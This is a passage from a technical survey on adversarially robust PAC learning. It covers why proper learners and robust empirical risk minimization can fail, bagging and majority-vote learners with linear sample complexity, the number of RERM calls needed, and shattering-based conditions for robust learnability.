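The earlier example of Cullina and colleagues uses points with integer coordinates in p dimensions. Each hypothesis predicts +1 at a single grid point, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 1. With negative examples at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in two dimensions, the attacker can reach (0, 0) from both examples, (0, 1) only from the first, (1, 0) only from the second, and (1, 1) from neither. The robust losses of the hypotheses that predict +1 at these four points therefore again take all four patterns. In p dimensions, a similar set of p examples gives v ≥ p, although d is still 1. But v cannot exceed 2p here, because the robust losses on negative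 examples mark axis-aligned boxes. In the construction of Montasser and colleagues, v has no limit even on the real line.

### Removing the safe hypotheses

A proper learner can succeed even when v is large. In the class with one hypothesis per bit string, a learner can ignore the data and return the hypothesis whose bits are all zero, which predicts +1 everywhere. No hypothesis in the class has lower robust risk under any distribution, because every one fails on all negative examples: it predicts −1 at only finitely many points, and the attacker can choose from infinitely many. On the integer grid, a learner can pick the positive point at random from a huge number of widely spaced candidates, and the attacker can almost never reach it.

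Montasser and colleagues therefore remove the safe hypotheses. For a sample size n, they apply the construction to 3n points and keep only the hypotheses whose string has exactly n ones. Each remaining hypothesis is vulnerable at n of the points and robust at the other 2n. The data distribution is uniform on some 2n of the points, all labeled +1. Only the hypothesis whose vulnerable points are the n points left out has zero robust error on this distribution. The learner has to find that hypothesis, or one close to it, from a sample that contains at most half of the 2n points.

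With n = 1, there are three points A, B and C, and three hypotheses, each vulnerable at a different point. The distribution is uniform over two of the points, chosen at random. Suppose the learner's only example is A. It should not return the hypothesis vulnerable at A, but it cannot tell whether the other point is B or C. If it returns the hypothesis vulnerable at B, its robust risk is 1/2 when the other point is B and zero when it is C. The average is 1/4, and no other choice does better.

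The same reasoning works for any n. A learner can avoid hypotheses that are vulnerable at points in the sample, but every hypothesis it can return is vulnerable at n points. Each unseen point belongs to the distribution with probability at least 1/2, so on average at least n/2 of the 2n points in the distribution are vulnerable and the robust risk is at least 1/4.

This is an average over all ways of choosing the 2n points, so for at least one choice the learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/4. The choice depends on the learning rule but not on the sample. Let q be the probability that the robust risk exceeds 1/8. Since risk cannot exceed 1, its expected value is at most q + (1 − q)/8, so q must be at least 1/7. So for every sample size n, there is a class with d = 1 on which every proper learner has, for some distribution, a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

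Every hypothesis in the class predicts +1 at all 3n points, so without an attacker the ordinary risk and generalization gap are both zero. RERM has zero robust error on the sample because some hypothesis in the class is perfectly robust, so its robust gap on the distribution chosen against it is at least 25 percentage points on average.

### One class for all sample sizes

Learners with much more data can still succeed on a class built for one sample size. With n = 100, the distribution has 200 points, and a sample of 1,000 examples misses any given point with probability about 0.7%. RERM can be vulnerable only at points missing from the sample, so its expected robust risk is at most 0.7%.

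To cover all sample sizes with a single class, Montasser and colleagues take infinitely many points with disjoint perturbation sets and divide them into groups of 3, 6, 9 and so on. Group m has 3m points and its own hypotheses, each vulnerable at m of those points. They then alter every hypothesis so that it also predicts −1 at the original points of all other groups, and combine all the hypotheses into one class.

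The VC dimension of the combined class is still 1. Only one hypothesis labels any given private point −1, so no shattered pair can contain a private point. Two original points from the same group always receive the same label. Two from different groups never both receive +1, because a hypothesis predicts +1 only at the original points of its own group. Every hypothesis labels all remaining points on the line +1.

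Suppose a proper learner has n examples and the data come from group n. Any hypothesis from another group is wrong at every point even without an attack, and the earlier argument covers the hypotheses from group n. So for every n, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. No sample size guarantees a robust risk of at most 1/8 with more than 6/7 confidence, so the sample complexity of proper robust learning is infinite.

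The distribution in this argument changes with n. RERM succeeds on the distributions from any one group once the sample is large enough, but the number of examples it needs grows without bound across the groups. PAC learning requires a single sample size that works for all distributions.

### What fails within the class

Uniform convergence fails on every sample. A sample of n examples from the distribution on 2n points of group n misses at least n of those points. Some hypothesis is vulnerable at exactly n points, all outside the sample, so it has zero robust error on the sample and a robust risk of 1/2.

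RERM fails because it may return a hypothesis of this kind. It can fail even when another proper learner succeeds. Suppose we add the constant hypothesis +1 to the combined class. The VC dimension rises to 2, because two points from different groups can now both receive +1. A proper learner that always returns the constant then succeeds without any data. RERM can still fail, because many other hypotheses also have zero robust error on the sample and RERM may return any of them.

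No rule for choosing a member of H robustly learns the original class. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, states that minimizing any surrogate for the robust training error can fail in the same way. This includes the smooth losses used to train networks, with or without a complexity penalty. Selecting a hypothesis on a validation set does not help either, because the lower bound applies to the total number of examples a learner uses, including those in the validation set. No penalty can make proper learning possible here, although one was enough in the problem with missing coordinates.

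Learning within H becomes possible if the learner has an easier goal. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) gives a family of relaxed robust losses for which ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension, with a sample complexity close to that of ordinary learning. However, if the worst-case loss for the class above were replaced by the average error over a perturbation drawn uniformly from the ball, each private point would have probability zero. Every hypothesis in group n would then have zero loss on that group's data, although an attacker could still use the private points.

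The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust learning by improper learners. The constant prediction +1, which is not in the original class, has zero robust risk on all the distributions used in the proof, so an improper learner that returns it needs no data. The theorem also does not show that RERM or proper learning fails on the classes used in practice. For several natural combinations of a class and an attacker, v is small enough that the robust gap vanishes at a known rate.

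### Linear classifiers and the shape of the perturbation sets

Cullina and colleagues used the linearity of signed distances to the boundary to prove that v is still p + 1 for halfspaces in p dimensions under norm-ball attacks. The last step of their proof shows why linearity limits v. Let sᵢ be the signed distance of example i, positive on the correct side and scaled so that the halfspace is robustly correct on the example when sᵢ > 1.

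As the halfspace varies, the vectors (s₁, …, sₙ) lie in a linear space of dimension at most p + 1. If n is larger than p + 1, some nonzero vector w is perpendicular to this space, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero. Suppose some halfspace were robustly correct exactly on the examples with wᵢ > 0. Then no term of Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − 1) would be negative and at least one would be positive, so the sum would be positive. But Σ wᵢsᵢ is zero, so the sum equals −Σ wᵢ, which is at most zero. So no halfspace produces this pattern of losses, and the robust loss class does not shatter the n examples.

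An attacker who can move points without limit in some directions makes v smaller than d. With 990 such directions in 1,000 dimensions, for example, v is 11 and d is 1,001. When v is smaller, fewer examples are enough to bring robust error on the sample close to robust risk. The risk can still be high, because a stronger attacker can raise the lowest robust risk in H but never lower it.

The argument for halfspaces requires every perturbation set to be a shifted copy of the same convex set. If the sets may have any shape, the adversarial VC dimension v is unbounded even for halfspaces in the plane. For any m, suppose m positive examples lie inside a circle and 2^m other points lie on the circle, one for each string of m bits. For each point on the circle, some halfspace labels that point −1 and all the other points and examples +1. Suppose also that the attacker can move example i to exactly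 those points on the circle whose strings have a 1 in position i. Then the halfspace that labels a string's point −1 has robust loss 1 on example i exactly when bit i of that string is 1. Every pattern of losses therefore occurs, so the robust loss class shatters all m examples. The adversarial VC dimension thus depends on both H and U, and it can be large even when H is simple.

### Finitely many perturbations

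If every perturbation set has at most k points, v is at most of order d log k. The constructions above show that the logarithm is necessary. The class with one hypothesis per bit string needs 2^(m−1) private points in each perturbation set, plus the original point, so m can be as large as 24 when k is ten million. For any class with d = 1, counting the labels of all perturbed copies shows that v is at most 28 at this k, so the construction comes close to the largest possible v.

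The class that defeats proper learners at sample size n involves 3n original points, so it needs more private points. At n = 10, each perturbation set needs about ten million of them. This number grows exponentially with n, so with k points per perturbation set, the construction defeats proper learners at sample sizes up to order log k. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the sample size needed for proper learning must sometimes include a factor of at least log k, whatever the VC dimension.

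The upper bound on the sample size took longer to reach this form. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, treat the problem as a zero-sum game between a learner and an adversary with k possible corruptions for each input. According to Montasser and colleagues, the 2018 version of this work gave an agnostic bound of order

(d · k log k + log(1/δ)) / α².

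The bound also covers RERM. Montasser and colleagues reduced the factor k log k to slightly more than log k, but only for an improper learner. For k equal to ten million, k ln k is about 160 million and ln k is about 16. They did not know whether RERM could achieve the same reduction. Montasser reports that the 2022 version of the work by Attias and colleagues settled this by showing that, in the realizable case, a single run of RERM succeeds with a sample of order d log k / α, up to smaller logarithmic factors. An improper learner can avoid the dependence on k.

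Digital images have finite perturbation sets. On CIFAR-10, the usual attack allows up to 17 values for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, so k can be as large as 17^3072, whose base-2 logarithm is about 12,600. Because k is finite, RERM eventually succeeds on any class of finite VC dimension, and the sample complexity of such a class on these images is finite. But the perturbation sets are large enough to allow a class with d = 1 on which every proper learner fails at a sample size of about 4,500.

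### Whether the construction is too artificial to matter

One can object that nobody would use this class. Its hypotheses are wrong only at isolated points chosen for the proof, and the class leaves out the constant prediction that would solve every problem in the proof. Classifiers used in practice usually make mistakes across whole regions of the input space.

The construction also works if each private point is replaced by a private region, provided that the regions of different hypotheses do not overlap, since at most one hypothesis still labels any given point −1. With continuous colour values, the attacker's perturbation set for a CIFAR-10 image is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, which can be divided into 2^3072 cubes of half its width. Using these smaller cubes as the private regions gives enough regions to make proper learners fail at a sample size of about 1,100. Requiring a minimum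 width for the regions limits the sample sizes at which the construction works, but this limit grows in proportion to the dimension.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) proves that there are classes with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even if it only has to compete with hypotheses that withstand larger perturbations than the attacker can make. The result holds in Euclidean space of any dimension, for attacks within a ball of any radius, and the larger radius can exceed the attacker's by any chosen factor. Placing the original points farther apart in the construction above is enough to show this. The perfect hypothesis then withstands much larger perturbations, but the learner still cannot identify it from the sample.

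The missing constant is a better reason to doubt that the theorem explains failures in practice. Proper learning fails here because no predictor in the class combines the strengths of its members, but a larger class may contain one. For example, a large neural network can represent a majority vote among smaller ones, so a learner that chooses from the larger class may return a predictor that only an improper learner could return for the smaller class. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper learning differ for any specific neural network architecture, with or without a limit on its weights.

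The theorem still rules out a general guarantee for proper learners based on VC dimension alone, so any proof that a proper learner succeeds must use some further property of the class, the attacker or the data. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) lists linear classifiers under balls of fixed radius, other simple margin structures and finite perturbation sets as cases where RERM is known to suffice. It adds classes over Euclidean space that satisfy a regularity condition, provided the learner is compared only with hypotheses that withstand slightly larger perturbations.

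## Learning robustly by combining hypotheses, from 2019 to 2026

The class that no proper learner can robustly learn is easy to learn robustly if the learner may return a majority vote. In the smallest version of the class, no two of the three hypotheses wrongly predict −1 at the same point, so at least two predict +1 at every point. Their majority vote therefore predicts +1 everywhere and has zero robust risk, although each hypothesis is vulnerable somewhere.

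Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that a learner that combines hypotheses by a suitable vote can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension against any attacker. The sample size in their proof can be exponential in the VC dimension. Two preprints, from August and September 2026, reduced it to the order needed for ordinary learning.

### The 2019 learner

The 2019 learner for the realizable setting first runs RERM on every subsample of s examples, where s is a fixed multiple of d. This produces one hypothesis per subsample, and at most (en/s)^s in total. The learner then searches for a vote among these hypotheses that makes no robust errors on the full sample.

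For this search, the learner replaces each training example with all of its perturbations, each with the original's label. This inflated data set is usually infinite, but only finitely many hypotheses have to vote on it, so many perturbations produce the same pattern of right and wrong predictions. The learner keeps one perturbation for each pattern. The dual VC dimension, d′, limits the number of patterns to (e²n/d)^(d·d′).

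A boosting algorithm then builds the vote. It puts a weight on every data point, picks a hypothesis whose weighted error is clearly below 1/2, raises the weight of the points that this hypothesis gets wrong, and repeats. The collection always contains a hypothesis with weighted error below 1/3. This can be shown by drawing s points from the reduced data set according to the weights. Ordinary PAC theory implies that, with positive probability, every hypothesis in H that is correct on these s points has weighted error below 1/3. Each of the s points is a perturbation of some training example. RERM on those examples returns a hypothesis that is correct on all their perturbations, including the s points, and the collection already contains this hypothesis.

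The number of rounds needed is proportional to the logarithm of the size of the reduced data set. After that many rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen hypotheses correctly classify any given perturbation of any training example, so their majority vote has zero robust error on the sample.

### Compression instead of uniform convergence

Zero robust error on the sample does not by itself guarantee low robust error on new data, since RERM also achieves it on the class where it fails. But the vote also depends on only a small part of the sample. Each of its N hypotheses is the output of RERM on s examples, so together they depend on only k = sN examples, and the remaining n − k act as test data.

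Suppose we fix in advance which k positions in the sample determine the predictor. If its robust risk exceeds α, it is robustly correct on all the other examples with probability at most (1 − α)^(n−k). There are at most n^k ways to choose the positions, and a union bound over them shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a vote with no robust errors on the sample satisfies

R_U ≤ (k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

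With k = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the robust risk is at most 9.3%. The supremum over U(x) does not complicate the argument, because each choice of positions gives a single predictor that does not depend on the test data. The union bound is over sets of examples, so the result does not depend on the complexity of the robust loss class.

Boosting takes of order d·d′·log(n/d) rounds, which would make k large. The learner therefore thins out the vote by keeping a random selection of about d′ of the chosen hypotheses, up to a constant. Uniform convergence for the dual class shows that some selection changes the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 at every point at once. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority stays correct. This reduces k to order d·d′, and the sample complexity becomes of order

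(d·d′·log(d·d′/α) + log(1/δ)) / α.

For halfspaces, d′ equals d, so the bound grows roughly as d². But a class with d = 10 can have d′ = 2,047, which makes their product 20,470. Of these two factors, ordinary learning depends only on d.

For the agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues adapted a reduction by David, Moran and Yehudayoff. The learner finds the largest part of the sample on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors, then boosts the realizable learner on that part. The resulting bound has a factor of 1/α² instead of 1/α, and additional logarithms.

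The algorithm is computationally infeasible even for small problems. It calls RERM about n^d times, and boosting needs time and memory of order n^(d·d′). With n = 1,000, d = 3 and d′ = 15, it would need about a billion calls and roughly 10^135 steps. The 2019 paper acknowledged that the rule might be impractical and suggested exploring bagging and other ensemble methods. It also left open whether the exponential dependence on d could be reduced to a linear one.

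### Few hypotheses fail at the same perturbation

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains one method on many resampled versions of the data and lets the results vote. Montasser proved in August 2026 that bagging RERMs achieves the linear dependence. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same realizable bound in September with a different resampling scheme and a different proof, and report that they had their results before the August preprint appeared. In both papers, a sample of order

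(d + log(1/δ)) / α

is enough in the realizable setting, for every perturbation map U. No general bound can be better by more than a constant, because the attacker who changes nothing is one of the cases it covers, and there the known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply.

Both proofs rely on the difference between two ways of counting failures. Let ĥ_S be the hypothesis that RERM returns on a random sample S, and let (x, y) be a fresh example. The expected robust risk of RERM is the average, over examples, of

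P_S[ ĥ_S(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ].

Here the attacker sees the trained hypothesis before choosing z. On the class that defeats proper learners, this average is at least 1/4 for a suitable distribution at every sample size. The second quantity makes the attacker commit to one perturbation against all the RERMs together:

a(x, y) = max over z in U(x) of P_S[ ĥ_S(z) ≠ y ].

Let a(x, y) be the largest share of robust empirical risk minimizers (RERMs) that a single perturbation of x can fool. A majority vote of these RERMs errs on a perturbation of x only if that perturbation fools at least half of them, which requires a(x, y) ≥ 1/2. Montasser shows that the average of a(x, y)² is at most a constant times d/n for any perturbation set U.

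The proof turns the robust problem into an ordinary one. It fixes one perturbation φ(x) for each x before any data are drawn. The functions h(φ(x)), with h in H, form a class of VC dimension at most d. RERM makes no mistakes at the points φ(xᵢ) in the training sample, since it is correct on all perturbations of the training examples. A known bound for learners that fit their sample perfectly then implies that the squared share of RERMs wrong at φ(x) is, on average, at most of order d/n. This holds for every φ, including the one that maps each x to the perturbation that the largest share of RERMs misclassify. This φ depends on the distribution and the learning rule but not on any particular sample, so it can be fixed in advance. The argument does not apply to a single trained hypothesis, because the worst perturbation for that hypothesis depends on the sample.

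In practice a learner has one sample and cannot draw thousands more, so Montasser's algorithm resamples from the one it has. It picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. It repeats this on the order of d′ + log(1/δ) times and returns the majority vote of the resulting predictors.

He analyzes resampling by applying the same bound to the uniform distribution on the n examples. A sample of n − 1 draws with replacement leaves out a given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. Every RERM trained on a sample that includes the example is robustly correct on it. So if half of the RERMs trained without the example err at some perturbation of it, at least 18% of all the RERMs err at that perturbation. By the bound on a(x, y), this can happen for at most order d of the n examples, however large n is.

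### At most 60d errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri's binomial bagging keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the resulting subset. The final prediction is a vote among the predictors trained on all 2ⁿ possible subsets. Their proof uses little more than counting.

Let S be a sample of n examples on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors. For each subset A of S, let h_A be the output of RERM on A. Example i is hard if the vote of the h_A over the 2^(n−1) subsets that omit i makes a robust error on it. For each hard example i, let zᵢ be a perturbation in U(xᵢ) on which this vote is wrong. The claim is that the number of hard examples, q, is at most 60d.

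Consider first how many errors the hypotheses make at the q fixed points. For each hard example i, at least half of the subsets omitting i give a hypothesis that errs at zᵢ. These make up at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ subsets. Averaged over all subsets, h_A therefore errs at q/4 or more of the q points. Some subsets may do better than that, but at least 1/16 of them must produce a hypothesis with q/5 or more errors. Otherwise the average would fall below

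q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

The points zᵢ and their labels are fixed, so each pattern of errors a hypothesis can make on these points corresponds to exactly one way it can label them. If q is at least d, there are therefore at most (eq/d)^d patterns, by the bound on the number of labelings. So some pattern with q/5 or more errors must come from a fraction of at least 1/(16·(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.

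But if h_A errs at zᵢ, then A cannot contain example i, since RERM is correct on every perturbation of the examples it receives. All subsets that produce the pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so. Comparing the two fractions gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, so the inequality fails. It also fails for larger q, because the left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. Hence q ≤ 60d.

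The vote determines a single perturbation for each hard example, and the proof evaluates all hypotheses at that one point. The proof can therefore count labelings, which is not possible when bounding the robust loss class directly.

Both preprints disclose that AI models helped develop the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came from repeated exchanges between themselves, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. The counting argument is short enough to check by hand.

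### From left-out examples to robust risk

A left-out example has the same distribution as a fresh one, so the expected robust risk of the vote trained on n − 1 examples is the expected number of hard examples divided by n, which is at most 60d/n. For d = 1, about 6,000 examples are enough to bring the expected risk down to 1%.

Markov's inequality would give a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but it would multiply the bound by 1/δ, or 20 for 95% confidence. Hanneke and Shaeiri, and also Montasser, avoid this with a technique that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each t from n/4 to n − 1, the learner trains one vote on the first t examples. Example t + 1 is new to that vote, so the votes' errors on their next examples estimate their average robust risk. Each of the first t + 1 examples is equally likely to have come last, so the counting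 bound limits the probability of an error at that step to 60d/(t + 1). Concentration inequalities for both steps show that the average robust risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

The final predictor takes the majority of these votes. If it is wrong at some perturbation of an example, at least half of the votes are wrong at the same perturbation, so its robust risk is at most twice their average robust risk.

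### The count on the class that defeats proper learners

For the class from 2019, the count can be calculated almost exactly. In the group with 3m points, each hypothesis is vulnerable at m points, and the data are uniform on 2m of the 3m points, all labeled +1. Only one hypothesis predicts −1 at any given private point. The vote without example i can therefore err at a perturbation of xᵢ only if that hypothesis is selected for at least half of the subsets omitting i. Those make up a quarter of all subsets, and at most four hypotheses can each be selected for a quarter.

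Each of them can be responsible for at most two hard examples. RERM never returns a hypothesis on a subset containing an example where it is vulnerable, so a hypothesis responsible for three hard examples could win only subsets that omit all three, and these are just an eighth of the total. There are thus at most 4 × 2 = 8 hard examples for any sample size and any m, compared with the 60 of the general bound. (If ties in the vote count as correct, the same reasoning leaves at most three.)

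After 999 examples, the vote's expected robust risk is therefore at most 8/1,000, or 0.8%. Every proper learner with the same amount of data has an expected robust risk of at least 25% on some distribution from the group with m = 999.

This result is an average over samples, so the vote can still fail on some of them. Some hypothesis is vulnerable only at points that the sample missed, and RERM may return it on every subset. The vote then equals that hypothesis and has the same robust risk, which can be as high as 1/2. The count shows that such samples are rare, because RERM would have to return the hypothesis vulnerable at each sample's missed points without information about which examples it has not been given.

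### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, RERM may err on its training examples, so the step that forces a subset to omit its hard examples no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare errors on kept and omitted examples. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any hypothesis in H makes on the sample. Among RERMs trained without example i, let aᵢ be the largest share that err on the same perturbation of xᵢ.

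Keep a random half of the examples. The best hypothesis for the full sample makes r/2 errors on the kept half on average, and RERM on that half does at least as well. On the omitted half, the expected number of errors at the chosen perturbations is half the sum of the aᵢ. The difference between omitted and kept errors is the correlation of an error pattern with random signs, at points fixed in advance, so the ordinary Rademacher complexity of H bounds it. The result is

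Σ aᵢ ≤ r + order √(dn).

Dividing by n gives an average share of at most r/n plus a term of order √(d/n), which is the ordinary agnostic rate.

A majority vote errs whenever aᵢ exceeds 1/2, so it could make up to 2Σaᵢ errors, and its robust risk could approach twice the lowest in H. The learner therefore uses the share of RERMs that predict +1 as a score and chooses the cut-off on held-out data. If the cut-off were picked at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error on example i would be aᵢ, and the expected number of errors would be Σaᵢ. Some cut-off must do at least as well as this average, and choosing it takes few examples because cut-offs on a single score have VC dimension 1.

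With a refinement that ignores small values of aᵢ, the final bound is

R_U(ĥ) ≤ R_min + C·( √(R_min·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ),

where R_min is the lowest robust risk in H and C is a constant. A sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/α² is thus always enough, as in ordinary agnostic learning, and fewer examples are enough when R_min is small. At R_min = 1%, the square-root term is a tenth of its largest possible value. Montasser obtains a weaker agnostic bound by reusing the 2019 reduction. It has an additional factor of ln² n under the square root, which at n = 10,000 increases that term about ninefold.

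### How many times the learner must call RERM

Exact bagging is as impractical as the 2019 learner. A set of 100 examples has about 10^30 subsets. A random selection of subsets works almost as well. The dual VC dimension determines how many the learner needs, because the vote over the sampled subsets has to match the exact vote at every point of the input space at once.

| Learner | Examples, realizable setting | Calls to RERM |
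|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | order (d·d′·log(d·d′/α) + log(1/δ))/α | order n^d |
| Montasser | order (d + log(1/δ))/α | order d′ + log(1/δ) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, exact | order (d + log(1/δ))/α | 2^t for the first t examples, for each of about 3n/4 values of t |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, sampled | order (d + log(1/δ))/α | order d′ + log(n/δ) for each of about 3n/4 values of t |

All calls within either form of bagging can run in parallel, whereas each boosting round has to wait for the previous one.

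The number of calls, rather than the number of examples, thus depends on the dual dimension d′. Montasser proves that this dependence is unavoidable for learners that access H only through RERM. For every d and every sample size, he constructs classes with d′ = 2^(d+1) − 1 that defeat any learner making at most d′ − 1 calls. On some class and some distribution with a perfectly robust hypothesis, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. At d = 10, 2,046 calls can be too few, however large the sample.

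The case d = 1, where d′ = 3, shows why. Every point in this construction has a common label, and at most one hypothesis disagrees with it. Suppose the learner makes two calls and receives f₁ and f₂, neither of which is the perfectly robust hypothesis. There is a point u with common label +1 where f₁ disagrees, and a point v with common label −1 where f₂ disagrees. At both points, f₁ predicts −1 and f₂ predicts +1. The learner therefore cannot use the two hypotheses to tell u from v, and a random relabeling of the points removes any other clue. The attacker can move positive examples to u and negative ones to v, so whatever the learner predicts at these points, it is wrong half the time on average.

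With a third hypothesis, a majority vote would always give the common label, since at most one of the three disagrees with it at any point. For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 hypotheses may disagree with that label at a point, so if the learner returns 2^(d+1) − 2 hypotheses, an attacker can find points where they split evenly. For each sample size, Montasser makes the class and the input space large enough that the learner cannot tell from the data which hypothesis is robust or how most points are labeled.

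Ordinary learning has no such requirement. Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging with about log n calls to ERM is optimal, and later work reduced the number of calls to three, combined by a vote. Robust learning can therefore require more computation than ordinary learning, even though it needs no more data in the worst case. The extra computation is moderate for halfspaces, and also for networks with threshold units, where d′ is polynomial in d.

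### Bringing the vote back into the class

For some classes, a proper learner can use the vote as well. The projection number of H is the smallest k, at least 2, with the following property: for any finite list of hypotheses in H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a 1/k share of the list disagrees with it. If k is finite, the learner can replace the vote by such a member. This member can err at a perturbation only if at least a 1/k share of the RERMs err there. Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the count with 1/k in place of 1/2 and obtain a proper robust learner with a sample complexity of order

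(k·d·log k + log(1/δ)) / α.

The class that proper learners cannot robustly learn has no finite projection number. In a large group, all but a tiny share of the hypotheses predict +1 at any given private point, but no member of the class predicts +1 at all of the group's points and private points.

### What the VC dimension controls now

Until 2026, the known bounds left open whether the VC dimension could determine the difficulty of robust learning, since they allowed for an exponential dependence on d. The VC dimension is now known to determine the robust error that the best learner can guarantee in the worst case over distributions and attackers. It still does not bound the robust gap of an arbitrary hypothesis in H. The 2019 class still contains hypotheses with no robust errors on the sample and a robust risk of 1/2, and each RERM in the vote may be one of them. The vote itself has a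 small gap in the realizable setting, because its robust risk is small and the gap is never larger than that risk.

The new bounds also remove quantities that appeared in earlier ones. When each U(x) has at most k points, the bound for bagging avoids the log k factor in the guarantee for a single RERM call. In the tolerant setting, where the learner competes only with hypotheses that withstand somewhat larger attacks, the best earlier bound depended on the input dimension p and the size of the tolerance. Montasser points out that bagging removes both dependences and the need for any tolerance.

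These results are consistent with the Gaussian model, where robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning but far fewer than the worst-case number for halfspaces, which is proportional to p.

On other distributions, the increase can reach the worst-case number. Suppose there are d pairs of points, and every hypothesis in H labels the first member of each pair +1 and the second −1. The attacker can move either member of pair i to a shared point zᵢ, and H contains every labeling of z₁, …, z_d. The data include only one member of each pair, chosen by a coin flip. Ordinary learning needs no examples because every hypothesis is correct on the data. A robust learner has to label zᵢ according to the member that occurs, and it can only guess for pairs it has not seen, so with d/2 examples its expected robust risk is at least 1/4. Robust learning therefore needs a number of examples proportional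 to d, but ordinary learning of H already needs that many when the data are the points zᵢ themselves. "No additional cost" means that the hardest case for robust learning is no harder than the hardest case for ordinary learning, and the two cases may involve different distributions.

### Adversarial training in place of RERM

Both algorithms treat RERM as a black box, and adversarial training is the usual approximation to it. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore ask whether voting among adversarially trained networks could improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting.

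Their theorem does not predict an improvement at the size of current experiments. For halfspaces on CIFAR-10, with d = 3,073 and n = 50,000 images, the bound 60d/n is about 3.7, but an error rate can never exceed 1. A class of networks that can fit any labels on the training images has d of at least n, so the bound is at least 60. Each voter is also trained on only part of the data, half of it in binomial bagging and about 63% in a bootstrap sample. Adversarially trained networks lose robust accuracy when they have fewer training images.

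Whether voting helps real networks depends on how often they fail at the same perturbation. The vote can be far more robust than its members if the perturbations that fool one network leave most of the others unaffected, but it fails on any test image for which a single altered version fools most of them. An experiment would have to attack the whole vote by searching for a single perturbation that fools at least half of the networks. Attacks on one network at a time could miss such perturbations and make the vote seem more robust than it is.

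## Which classes can be learned robustly, and under which definitions

A learner that combines hypotheses needs on the order of d/α examples, where d is the VC dimension, even against the attacker who makes the class hardest to learn. Against a particular attacker, far fewer examples may be enough. Some classes with infinite VC dimension are robustly learnable.

### Learnable classes with infinite VC dimension

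A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary, and Montasser and colleagues gave an example in 2019 that shows why it isn't necessary. Let H contain every function from an infinite input space to the two labels. H shatters every finite set, so ordinary learning is impossible. Suppose the attacker can replace any input with any other, so that U(x) is the whole space. Any hypothesis that predicts both labels somewhere then fails on every example, so the learner only has to compete with the two constant hypotheses. In the realizable setting, the learner needs only one example to identify the correct constant. In the agnostic setting, it has to find the more common label, which takes a sample of order log(1/δ)/α², as with estimating the bias of a coin.

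Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) describe a less extreme case in *Adversarially Robust Learning*. Inputs have infinitely many features, H contains the halfspaces through the origin, and the attacker can change all but k of the features at will. A halfspace can be robust only if it ignores the features the attacker can change, so the learner drops those features and learns a halfspace in k dimensions.

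In these examples, a class can be robustly learnable even when its best hypothesis has high robust risk, because the learner only has to match that hypothesis. If both labels are equally common and the attacker can make any substitution, the best hypothesis has a robust risk of 1/2.

### Shattering under attack

An exact condition for robust learnability has to take the attacker into account. One candidate uses w, the largest number of inputs whose whole perturbation sets H can label in every possible way, giving each set a single label. For linear predictors and Euclidean balls of radius ε, this means shattering the inputs with a margin of ε, and w equals the fat-shattering dimension.

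A finite w is necessary for robust learning, because the coin-flip argument from ordinary classification applies to the shattered sets. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that it is not sufficient, by extending the earlier example of paired points to infinitely many pairs. The perturbation balls of the inputs aᵢ and bᵢ touch at a single point uᵢ, and H contains every labeling of these shared points. Every hypothesis predicts +1 on the rest of the ball around aᵢ and −1 on the rest of the ball around bᵢ, so no ball can be labeled entirely +1 by one hypothesis and entirely −1 by another, and w = 0. Yet a learner can only guess the label of uᵢ for pairs it has not seen, and with infinitely many pairs no sample size is enough.

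The robust shattering dimension s takes these shared points into account. H robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_s if each zᵢ is a perturbation of two inputs aᵢ and bᵢ (which may coincide) and, for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_s, a single hypothesis does the following for all i:

- if yᵢ = +1, it predicts +1 on all of U(aᵢ);
- if yᵢ = −1, it predicts −1 on all of U(bᵢ).

The robust shattering dimension is the largest s for which such points exist. It is infinite for the class of pairs, and in general w ≤ s ≤ d. Montasser and colleagues proved that robust learning needs at least order (s + log(1/δ))/α examples in the realizable setting and (s + log(1/δ))/α² in the agnostic setting. They left open whether a finite s is also sufficient.

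### The global one-inclusion graph

The exact condition came in 2022 from a generalization of the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1994 for ordinary learning. The original graph is defined for a fixed set of n inputs. Each vertex is a labeling that some hypothesis gives those inputs, and an edge joins two labelings that differ at exactly one input. An orientation gives every edge a direction.

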